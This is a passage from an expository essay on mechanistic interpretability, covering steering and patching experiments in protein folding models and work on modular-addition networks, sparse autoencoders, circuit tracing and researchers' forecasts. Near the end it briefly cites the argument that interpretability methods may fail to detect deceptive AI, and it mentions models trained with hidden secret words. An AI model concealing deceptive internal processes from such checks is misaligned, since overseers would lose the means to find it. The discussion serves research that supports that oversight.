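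In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence representation determines the outcome in early blocks, and the pair representation does so in late ones. Early patches to the pair representation fail in these models because later blocks overwrite them with information from the target's sequence representation. In Boltz-1, the sequence representation doesn't feed into the pair representation after the short alignment module, which may be why early pair patches persist.

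The figures in the table cover only pairs of proteins for which the full patch worked, so they could exaggerate the effect. For early sequence patches the exaggeration is small, since ESMFold's rate falls only from 40% to 37% when all pairs are included. If the selected pairs are about 40% of the total, they contribute 0.4 × 40 = 16 of the 37 percentage points, and the other 21 must come from pairs for which the full patch failed. A patch in one block would then have worked on about a third of those pairs. Many full patches may therefore have failed because replacing every block damages the prediction, rather than because the region could not become a hairpin. The selection matters more for late pair patches in ESMFold, where the rate falls from 25% to 15% when all pairs are included.

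Patched structures are also somewhat less realistic. No atoms overlapped in 93% of ESMFold's normal predictions, compared with 80% after a patch in one block and 63% after a patch in every block. The team also used a design program to propose new sequences for each patched backbone, then tested whether folding models would fold them into the same shape. When only structures that passed this test were counted, ESMFold's peak rates fell slightly, to 35% for sequence patches and 22% for pair patches, and Boltz-1's rate for sequence patches fell from 15% to 7%.

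### How chemical information reaches the pair representation

Early patches to the sequence representation most likely affect the final shape through the operation that uses it to update the pair representation. Lu and colleagues tested this by patching the sequence representation at the first block and tracking the pair vectors. Within about ten blocks, the target's pair vectors had moved towards the donor's. When the team froze the sequence-to-pair update during those blocks, the pair vectors did not move.

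They also switched off the path from sequence to pair for fifteen blocks at a time. This led to fewer hairpins if the blocks began early in the trunk, but had no effect if they began at block 12 or later in ESMFold and OpenFold, or at block 4 or later in Boltz-1. Switching off the path from pair to sequence made little difference anywhere.

Charge is one property that travels along this path. A probe predicting residue i's charge from the pair vector zᵢⱼ did little better than chance at the first block, improved over roughly the first fifteen blocks, and became somewhat less accurate near the end of the trunk. In Boltz-1, the improvement came during the alignment module, as one would expect from its design.

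### Charge steering

If the charge direction in a model's states has the same role in its predictions as charge has in natural hairpins, making one helix more positive and its neighbour more negative should draw the two together. Lu and colleagues did this in the early blocks with

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + αv for residues in the first helix,

sᵢ′ = sᵢ − αv for residues in the second,

where v is the charge direction. The input sequence did not change.

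At its best, this push turned the helices into a hairpin in 20% of cases in ESMFold, 20% in OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. When the team repeated the experiment with random directions of the same size and variance, the typical direction produced hairpins in at most 0.2% of cases, and 95% of directions produced them in less than 1%.

The direction might still represent some other property that differs between the two groups of residues, such as side-chain length, since two of the positive amino acids, lysine and arginine, have especially long side chains. Giving both strands of a natural hairpin the same charge helps to rule this out. The strands moved apart both when they became more positive and when they became more negative. If v represented length, pushing both strands up should have a different effect from pushing both down. The strands repel in both cases and attract when the signs differ,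 as electric charges do.

In proteins of at most 40 residues, a weak intervention had almost no effect, stronger ones moved the strands steadily further, and the effect then levelled off. However, according to the project page for *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, the whole protein begins to collapse when the opposite charges become very strong, either because the attraction is so great or because the internal states no longer resemble any that occurred in training.

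These results don't necessarily contradict the outside tests in which AlphaFold 3 kept ATP in a pocket that had lost its positive residues. A model can use charge when it folds a chain and still place a familiar ligand mostly from memorized training examples. The two sets of results also come from different models.

### Hydrophobicity steering

A helix on the surface of a protein usually has an oily side facing the interior and a polar side facing the water. To test whether the models use this difference, Lu and colleagues built a second direction from the average states of only uncharged amino acids. The oily group was isoleucine, valine, leucine, phenylalanine, methionine and alanine, and the polar group was asparagine, glutamine, serine, threonine and glycine. In 500 helical proteins, they pushed the oily side towards polar and the polar side towards oily, which should make the helix turn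 over.

| Model | Exposure of the originally oily side | Exposure of the originally polar side |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 23% to 66% (+43 points) | 49% to 26% (−23) |
| OpenFold | 23% to 62% (+39) | 49% to 22% (−27) |
| Boltz-1 | 23% to 47% (+24) | 49% to 17% (−32) |

Random directions and pushes in late blocks did not have this systematic effect. The result is in some ways more impressive than the one for charge, because a biochemist would have predicted both changes and which way each would go, and the changes are large in all three models. It also does not depend on charged residues. But the two groups of amino acids differ in other ways too, so the direction may include more than oiliness.

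### Distances in the late blocks

By the late blocks, patching the sequence representation no longer has any effect, and the pair representation contains information about distance. Lu and colleagues trained a probe on 400 proteins to read the distance between residues i and j as

d̂ᵢⱼ = w · zᵢⱼ + b,

and tested it on 200 others. Its R², the share of the variation in distance that it accounts for, was low at the first block and rose to about 0.9 in the late blocks of all three models.

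The probe in Liu and colleagues' study of ESMFold reached an R² of only 0.67 on the final pair vectors. The two results need not conflict, because R² depends on how much the distances vary. A probe with a typical error of 5 ångströms gets an R² of 0.9 if distances vary by about 16 ångströms around their average, but 0.67 if they vary by about 9. The two teams used different proteins and samples of pairs, so the variation in distances may have differed too.

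Even at an R² of 0.9, the probe recovers the structure only roughly. If the distances have a standard deviation of 10 ångströms, its typical error is about 3 ångströms, much larger than the errors in a good prediction. The pair vectors must contain geometric information that the probe misses, either in other directions or in a form that no weighted sum can read.

The structure module uses the pair representation as a kind of map. When Lu and colleagues multiplied all the final pair vectors by a number between 0 and 2, the predicted protein shrank or expanded accordingly. Multiplying the sequence representation had no detectable effect. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (Hayes and Krishnan, 2025) reports consistent results from an independent experiment on 154 proteins. Setting OpenFold's final pair representation to zero severely reduced accuracy,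 whereas setting the representation of the aligned sequences to zero did little harm to predictions for short proteins but more to those for long ones. The final pair representation may therefore not contain everything the structure module needs.

Contacts can also be read from the number β(zᵢⱼ), through which the pair representation influences attention between residues. In ESMFold's late blocks, this number separates contacts from non-contacts almost perfectly. But in the earlier ESMFold study, blocking its influence after a pair patch only slightly reduced the number of hairpins. The hairpin evidently reached the output mostly by another route, so the prediction hardly depends on the contact information in β, even though a probe can read it easily.

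To steer distance, Lu and colleagues took the residue pairs that would face each other in a hairpin and pushed their vectors towards smaller distances:

zᵢⱼ′ = zᵢⱼ − 20σŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length one, and σ is the standard deviation of the pair vectors along that direction. The push was applied in ten consecutive blocks and worked best in the middle and late blocks, where it produced hairpins in 18% of cases in ESMFold, 17% in OpenFold and 16% in Boltz-1.

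If distances have a standard deviation of 10 ångströms, a push of 20 standard deviations lowers the probe's reading by about 190 ångströms. This takes it well past the 5.5 ångströms typical of facing strands, to an impossible distance far below zero. How unusual the whole vector becomes depends on how much vectors vary in the other directions. If all 128 directions varied equally and independently, a typical vector would lie about 11σ from the average (√128 = 11.3), and a pushed one about 23σ. If most of the variation lay in other directions, the push would be small relative to the total variation.

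*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in models that read only sequences. Larger pushes took the states further from their normal range. A correction that brought them back made steering more effective, so much smaller pushes were enough. A similar correction might show whether distance steering in folding models needs pushes of 20 standard deviations.

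The direction of the push matters, however, and its size alone does not explain the effect. In a version that increased the distances, steering along ŵ moved the chosen residues 10.9 ångströms further apart on average across the three models, while a random push of matching size moved them by 0.2 ångströms. The experiment does not establish whether distance has the same effect at the values it takes in normal predictions.

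### Contacts between distant parts of the chain

A hairpin involves at most a few dozen neighbouring residues. To test contacts over longer distances, Lu and colleagues patched pairs of segments that lay a median of 132 residues apart. The two segments touched in the donor but were an average of 24.5 ångströms apart in the target. A patch counted as successful if it brought the intended residues within 8 ångströms of each other.

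| Model | Pair patch | Sequence patch | Random change to the pair vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 46.1% | 47.7% | 7.8% |
| OpenFold | 52.3% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| Boltz-1 | 73.2% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

Donors whose segments did not touch never produced the contact, and they pushed the target's segments 3 to 7 ångströms further apart. This control matters because a disturbed protein may contract, which brings distant residues together by accident. The random changes did contract the whole chain by 2 to 3 ångströms, measured by its radius, while the donors with touching segments hardly changed its size. These donors also had 76% to 92% of the new contacts between the segments, compared with 12% to 19% for random changes.

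This is the strongest patching result because it is specific, involves distant residues and has a good control. More complicated patterns were harder to transfer. Patches from four-stranded sheets produced the intended arrangement in 15% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and the representation. Success also fell as targets got longer. The full hairpin patch worked in 43% of ESMFold's shortest targets and 28% of those with more than 800 residues, and success declined similarly in the other two models.

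### Moving states from one model to another

Stein and Raidl's argument about learning opacity raised the question of whether separate training runs produce the same features. Lu and colleagues have evidence on this from networks that differ in more than their starting weights. They ran two models on the same proteins and looked for a simple translation between their pair vectors, of the form

z_B ≈ z_A · Σ_A^(−1/2) · R · Σ_B^(1/2),

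after subtracting the averages. The first factor, Σ_A^(−1/2), rescales model A's vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. R rotates them, and Σ_B^(1/2) gives them the spread of model B's vectors. A rotation can't compute anything new, so the translation works only if both models already arrange the information in much the same way.

In the middle and late blocks, translated OpenFold vectors accounted for about 90% of the variation in ESMFold's vectors, and translated Boltz-1 vectors accounted for about 75%. Shuffling the correspondence between residue pairs eliminated the match.

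The next experiment used translated vectors as patches. Patching ESMFold with its own hairpin states produced hairpins in up to about 22% of cases, compared with about 15% for translated states from OpenFold and 10% for those from Boltz-1. All three kinds of state worked in the same late blocks. Transfer in other directions was often weaker. On matched cases, states from other models reached on average 64% of the success of the receiving model's own states in ESMFold, 35% in OpenFold and 22.5% in Boltz-1. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

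Final states transferred better between models. When one model ran its full trunk and another model's structure module produced the coordinates, 65% to 78% of the hairpins remained. On 200 proteins for which the models predicted clearly different folds, the resulting structure was closer to the prediction of the model that supplied the pair state than to that of the model that supplied the structure module.

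The protein with databank code 1d20 shows how inserting one model's internal state into another could help to explain an error. ESMFold predicts the protein's measured fold, while OpenFold and Boltz-1 predict the same wrong one. OpenFold's prediction scores 0.52 for agreement with the measured distances, where 1 is perfect. Inserting ESMFold's pair state into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier raised the score to at most 0.55, but inserting it at block 28 or later raised it to at least 0.98. Evidently, some operation between those blocks replaces the right geometry with the wrong one. This narrows the search from 48 blocks to a handful, though it does not identify the step that causes the error.

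The agreement between the three models makes it less likely that the representation is an accident of one training run. But the models are not independent, because they learned largely from the same public structures and their designs all derive from AlphaFold. A network with no pair representation would be a better test. Lu and colleagues name one such network, SimpleFold, but have not yet studied it.

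### Evidence from other groups

The closest independent test is *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which fitted probes for helices, strands and coil (stretches that are neither) and used them to steer Boltz-1's sequence representation. At the end of the trunk, a push of 16 typical deviations raised the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points and the share in coil by 6.1, relative to a random push. The model's confidence hardly changed. The push was only 15% to 19% as long as the whole state, so even many deviations along one direction can be a small change to the state overall.

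The strand direction identified strand residues well, but pushing along it at thirteen different depths never raised the share of strands by more than 0.3 points. Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that this is because strands depend on how residues pair up. That information is in the pair representation, and Boltz-1's trunk has no path to it from the sequence representation. A helix needs no such pairing, so a push on each residue can be enough. This explanation fits the results of Lu and colleagues, who made hairpins in Boltz-1 by steering the pair vectors. It also fits steering in protein language models, where *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* reports consistent success for only one of four structural patterns, helices. But the explanation is untested, because Jedryszek and colleagues did not edit the pair vectors.

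Removing information proved harder than adding it. When Jedryszek and colleagues removed the helix or coil direction, the share of residues in that state changed by at most 0.4 points. Equalising the average states of helix, strand and coil residues also had little effect on the predicted structures. A more flexible probe could still partly recover the labels after a similar erasure, so Boltz-1 may store the same information in several forms. Liu and colleagues similarly found that switching off any single feature barely changed ESMFold's output. These results don't show that the models can do without the information, just as removing AlphaFold 2's components one at a time did not show that each was dispensable.

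Liu and colleagues also provide independent evidence that information in ESMFold flows mainly from the sequence representation to the pair representation. By their measure, the sequence representation accounts for about a third of what determines the pair features, while the pair representation accounts for only about 6% of what determines the sequence features. This matches the finding that switching off the path from pair to sequence has little effect on hairpins.

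Other groups have used internal states to control predictions without trying to explain them. *ConforNets* (2026) adapts the states of OpenFold3 to make it predict other shapes of a protein, and describes earlier work that induced alternative shapes of membrane proteins with a single adjustment to AlphaFold 2's states. *FoldSAE* (2025) reports graded control over the amounts of helix and strand in a model that designs proteins. Together, these results are strong evidence that internal states control the predicted shape, but Jumper's distinction implies that control is possible without understanding.

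None of these groups has repeated the central patching experiments. Lu and colleagues have published code for the main ESMFold experiments, but it does not fully cover the other two models or the added controls. They acknowledge that their paper does not fully specify some settings needed to reproduce those controls.

### How far this decomposes the computation

In the two-stage account, early blocks copy chemical information about single residues into vectors for pairs of residues, later blocks build up distances in those vectors, and the structure module turns the result into coordinates. This is a decomposition because it identifies parts, their roles and their order. The account also supports predictions that nobody could make from the code alone, for example that giving two strands equal negative charge will separate them, or that changing the chemical information will have little effect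 once the late blocks begin.

These experiments count against the no-concept reading of opacity, but only for charge, hydrophobicity and distance. Researchers chose these quantities in advance, so the experiments could not have discovered one that no one had thought to look for. A pair vector also has 128 dimensions, and a distance direction accounts for only one of them.

The order of the two stages follows partly from the design. ESMFold's pair representation starts with little more than the positions of residues along the chain, and its structure module gets the geometry mainly from the final pair vectors. Chemical information therefore has to enter the pair representation before the trunk can turn it into distances. Training also rewarded ESMFold for accurate distances in its last pair vectors. It was less predictable that most of the transfer into the pair representation would end after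 about a dozen blocks in ESMFold and OpenFold, although the path stays open in all 48. In Boltz-1 that path exists only at the start, and pair patches work from block 3 to the end of the trunk, so its "late" stage covers nearly the whole network. The two stages in Boltz-1 therefore reflect how engineers connected the modules at least as much as what training produced.

The account also does not predict which interventions will fail. About 60% of full patches did not produce the donor's motif, and charge steering failed in 80% of cases even in the two models where it worked best. Failures are expected, since opposite charges alone rarely hold a real hairpin together. But a complete account would include the other conditions a target has to meet, and nobody can yet tell from a target's internal states whether an intervention will work.

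Hayes and Krishnan bypassed OpenFold's operations one kind at a time and found that different proteins depended on different ones. Longer proteins relied more on one of the attention operations on the aligned sequences, and shorter proteins relied more on the attention that compares triangles of residues. Bypassing another triangle operation had widely varying effects that length did not explain. The model was not retrained after each bypass, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar internal states. Even so, one description of the trunk may not fit every protein equally well.

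The largest gap in these experiments is that they don't explain how the trunk turns chemistry into geometry. Charge steering changes an input to this process and distance steering changes its output, but neither shows how the trunk combines the effects of a pair of opposite charges with those of a nearby oily residue or a strand that already occupies the space. Patching is limited in the same way. It shows which representation determines whether one short region becomes a helix or a hairpin, but a whole fold involves many regions whose structures constrain one another. Swapping the final pair state can transfer an entire fold, but only because the donor model has already computed it.

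Two processes could fill this gap. The trunk might combine chemical preferences and geometric constraints by general rules, or it might use the chemistry to match the sequence to a known fold and then retrieve that fold's distances. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3's internal states, supports the second. It reports that accuracy survives heavy damage to the alignment but collapses without one, and that a few distantly related sequences help more than many nearly identical ones. It concludes that AlphaFold 3 uses the alignment to activate structural knowledge stored in its weights, and calls the model "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm". This conclusion may not carry over directly to ESMFold, which needs no alignment. Both processes would also have chemistry enter early and distances appear late, so that order does not distinguish them. The missing part of the explanation could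 be short if the trunk works by general rules. If it works mainly by recognition, the explanation would have to include the stored folds, and its length would depend on how far those folds reduce to common pieces.

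## How far language models and other networks have been decomposed

Nobody has yet found the rules by which a folding trunk turns chemistry into geometry. Research on other networks can help show whether this gap is typical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposals. Researchers have come close to completing all three for some very small networks, but not for a large language model.

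### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success involves the network, mentioned earlier, that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The method resembles adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the hours start again after 12. Each hour is an angle of 30°, so one can add hours by adding angles.

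The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, which give the position of a point on a circle. It combines two such points using these identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

On the clock, 10 is an angle of 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is an angle of 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give

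cos(x + y) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1. On a 12-hour clock its neighbours score 0.87, but on a circle with 113 positions they score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network solves this by using five circles at once. Adding one to a number moves it 14 positions around the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions around the others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5, while the answers just above and below it total about −2.

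Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced the outputs of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas, its error rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles from the output greatly increased the error. Removing everything else cut the error by 70%, so the part of the output that the explanation left out was mostly noise.

The network's representation is distributed, with each input spread over 128 numbers and a typical neuron responding to many different inputs. By my count from the layer sizes, the network has roughly 227,000 weights, but one page is enough to explain how it adds.

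 Being distributed did not prevent a short and accurate decomposition.

This network was easy to explain, however, because the mathematics of addition is already known. Nanda and colleagues say that larger networks would need automated methods.

Their account also explains why the network seemed to switch suddenly from memorising examples to using the general method after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five circles and found that the method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. In this small case, research reduced what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

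### A dispute over the middle step

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a simpler form of attention and found what looked like a different procedure. They called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network places numbers on circles too, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, this gives:

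| Numbers | Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. Zhong and colleagues used 59 positions, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. A Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The extra circles help because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

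Zhong and colleagues concluded that small design changes can lead networks to learn different algorithms from the same data. If so, explaining one network might reveal little about the next. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks of both kinds, including ones Zhong and colleagues had published, and found almost the same flat disc of midpoints in each. They argue that networks could in theory combine the inputs as the Clock does, but do not in practice.

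*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the networks share. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several circles leaves only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions.

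So an explanation that had passed many tests seems to have been wrong about an intermediate step. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also goes through the same steps. The second kind is harder to establish, even for a network this small. But the revised explanation is still short, and it applies to more networks than the original did.

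### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Nobody has a short rule for producing language, so researchers can't look for one in a language model as they did for addition. They often start by measuring how much of the model's internal states a sparse autoencoder can rebuild. A team at OpenAI found that the error at one layer of GPT-4 followed the formula

L = A · n^(−α) + B,

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B does not. Suppose that α is 0.25, B is 5%, and the first term starts at 10%. Making the dictionary 16 times larger halves the first term, so the total error falls from 15% to 10%. Another 16-fold increase brings it to 7.5%, and no dictionary brings it below 5%.

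Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the dictionaries miss, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They could predict about half of the error from weighted sums of the numbers in the original state. This half probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. This second half damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

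That persistent part of the error shrank when more features could be active at once. It therefore limits how accurate a description can be with a fixed number of active features, but an accurate description may still exist. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ESMFold.

One possible cause is that the states lie on curved surfaces, which straight directions fit badly. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the geometry of a layer's states helped to predict how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial surfaces, the more strongly curved ones left more error at the largest dictionary size tested.

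This need not be a permanent limit. Suppose that states lie on a circle and only one feature can be active at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 2.3% of a state's squared length. With 120 directions, it is about 0.02%. Adding more features to the dictionary can make the error as small as one likes. If two features can be active at once, four directions (right, left, up and down) are enough to describe every point exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise points out that curvature alone does not establish a permanent error. It would be better to describe the states as a circle, but an autoencoder that looks only for separate directions does not provide that description.

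The usual measure of error can also mislead. In many language models, a few extremely large values make one direction account for most of the variation in the states. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variation, a dictionary that captures it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still explains 99.97%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a nearly identical case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The high scores of ESMFold's dictionaries would mean less if one direction dominated its states too.

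Delisle and Tan also trained several autoencoders on the same states from different random starts. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run. When they removed the main direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred, depending on the model. The method had therefore caused most of the instability in the top features. But across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the correction. Many features may therefore depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model.

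### Circles, spheres and character counts

Researchers have found several curved features directly. Language models represent the months of the year on a circle, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that they represent star positions on a sphere. These shapes match what they represent, since January follows December and the night sky looks like the inside of a sphere.

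A curved feature can also be part of a computation. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains how a model does this. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a rippling curve, and attention operations twist the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width. The ripples let the curve fit into few dimensions while keeping different counts far enough apart to distinguish. This explanation breaks the computation into parts and steps, although the parts are not single directions.

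Some of these shapes also affect models' outputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving a model's state gradually along a curve for colour or temperature changes its answers smoothly. Ordinary autoencoders may capture such shapes in pieces. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), small groups of features, such as twelve related to months, together traced out curves. The researchers chose the groups by inspecting the features, so the result shows that the curves can be recovered, but not that an automatic method would find them.

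Curved features therefore don't prevent decomposition, although they violate the assumption that each feature is one direction. The decomposition may even be shorter, because a single curve can replace dozens of features that each mark a small part of it.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state, provide a stronger counterexample to the idea that features are directions. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks encoded each item's position in the size of its contribution to the state, so the same item contributed much more in one position than in another.

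Decimal numbers work in a similar way. In 372, the 3 counts for 300, the 7 for 70 and the 2 for 2. One can read the digits by finding the largest part, subtracting it, and then finding the next. All three digits lie along the same line, so no direction stands for "the second digit is 7". Engels and colleagues describe such features as onion-like, since one has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

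A probe or an autoencoder that looks for a direction for each position would fail on a network that stores a sequence by magnitude. But Csordás and colleagues worked out the storage scheme and used it to change chosen items in the sequence. The larger networks they trained used ordinary directions instead, so magnitude-based storage may be mostly a solution for networks with too little capacity.

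### How much circuit tracing explains

Finding a language model's features does not explain how the model combines them. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that trains a second network to imitate the model's perceptron layers using sparse features that researchers can label. Researchers then use this network in place of those layers, run one prompt, and graph which features contributed to other features and to the answer.

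Anthropic applied this method to its Claude models. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

The graphs explain much less than a model's whole behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic also says that, even on short and simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs hours to understand a graph. The success rate doesn't measure how much of the computation is captured, since a satisfying graph may omit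 most of it. The prompts that researchers choose also need not resemble those that users write. More generally, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against treating the variation explained in a state, the share of paths in a graph and the share of successful prompts as estimates of the same quantity.

Other groups have since built their own versions. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe tools that let researchers outside Anthropic check the method on small public models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

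A graph can also show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the most common kind of substitute on a small artificial model whose true computation was known. The substitute sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links that gave the same answers. In the Dallas case, such an error would make the model seem to go straight from Dallas to Austin. Training the substitute to use few features encouraged this error, because direct links need fewer features. A simple graph is therefore not necessarily faithful, though the evidence that this error occurs in real language models is preliminary.

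### Networks trained to be sparse

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple Python coding tasks, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

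A person can follow every step of one circuit, which determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which kind of mark opened it. A later attention operation uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text.

The team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because current processors save little time when multiplying by zero. The team also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making the weights sparser reduced the model's ability, as one would expect if tangled arrangements are more efficient. But larger models offered a better compromise between ability and readability,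 so the results don't establish a fixed limit. They also don't show how any existing network works, because a sparse model may do the same task differently.

### Putting internal states into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presents a newer method that describes internal states in ordinary English without using a dictionary. A copy of the language model receives an internal state in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second model then tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more of the original information the description must have preserved.

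According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Anthropic researchers found the descriptions informative on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The method can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But the descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make them less frequent. This serious weakness may follow from how the method is trained. A false sentence can help the second model rebuild a state if it points to roughly the right region, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that each sentence is true.

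A description of one layer can also miss information held in others. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on models that researchers had trained with a secret word, such as "snow" or "ship". For six of these models, descriptions of an early layer revealed the word more reliably than descriptions of layer 24, even though the describing model had been trained on layer 24. A version that received 28 layers at once was more sensitive to information in early layers.

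Even a true description says what a state contains and not how the model computed it.

### Forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for optimism in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that recent work had removed the main obstacle to understanding models, because autoencoders could separate features in superposition and circuit tracing could follow them through a computation. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI and bet that researchers would achieve it within five to ten years. In the nearer term, Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei's main worry was that AI would become very powerful before interpretability matured. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had begun using these methods to help check new models before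 release.

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might have a billion. If each feature had a five-word label, a billion labels would fill about 50,000 books of 100,000 words each, more than a person could read.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that mechanistic interpretability was unlikely to succeed. They doubted that anyone could compress the workings of a large model, which takes up about a terabyte, into an explanation a person could grasp. They noted that meteorologists don't explain the weather by following individual molecules. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. In one case, researchers at DeepMind spent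 months studying how a large model answers multiple-choice questions, and their explanation held only partly when the questions changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is close to the no-shortcut reading and faces the same objection as Søgaard's, since a large network may still have a short explanation. But a language model has to store an enormous number of facts, and a complete explanation of what it does could not leave them all out. Their comparison with meteorology supports only a more limited conclusion, close to Stein and Raidl's case for coarse-graining. They recommend studying patterns spread across many neurons, and the charge direction in ESMFold is such a pattern. So they argue mainly against explaining networks from the smallest parts up, not against every kind of decomposition.

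Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the addition network, became less ambitious about interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that the methods' errors could hide what researchers were looking for, and that failing to find a dangerous process does not show that it is absent. His team at Google DeepMind had also found that autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team gave up the aim of complete reverse engineering in favour of partial understanding that helps with a specific problem, partly because practical tasks give clear feedback about whether a method works.

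Amodei and Nanda disagree less than these statements suggest. A scan that detects most problems needs only a partial decomposition, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list pragmatic and ambitious research as separate approaches. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

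The ambitious approach assumes that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The addition network supports the principle, and nothing in the work on language models refutes it. But the principle covers only what a network does by general rules, and a folding model may work largely by recognising stored folds.

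## Whether mature interpretability would make explanatory vocabulary unnecessary

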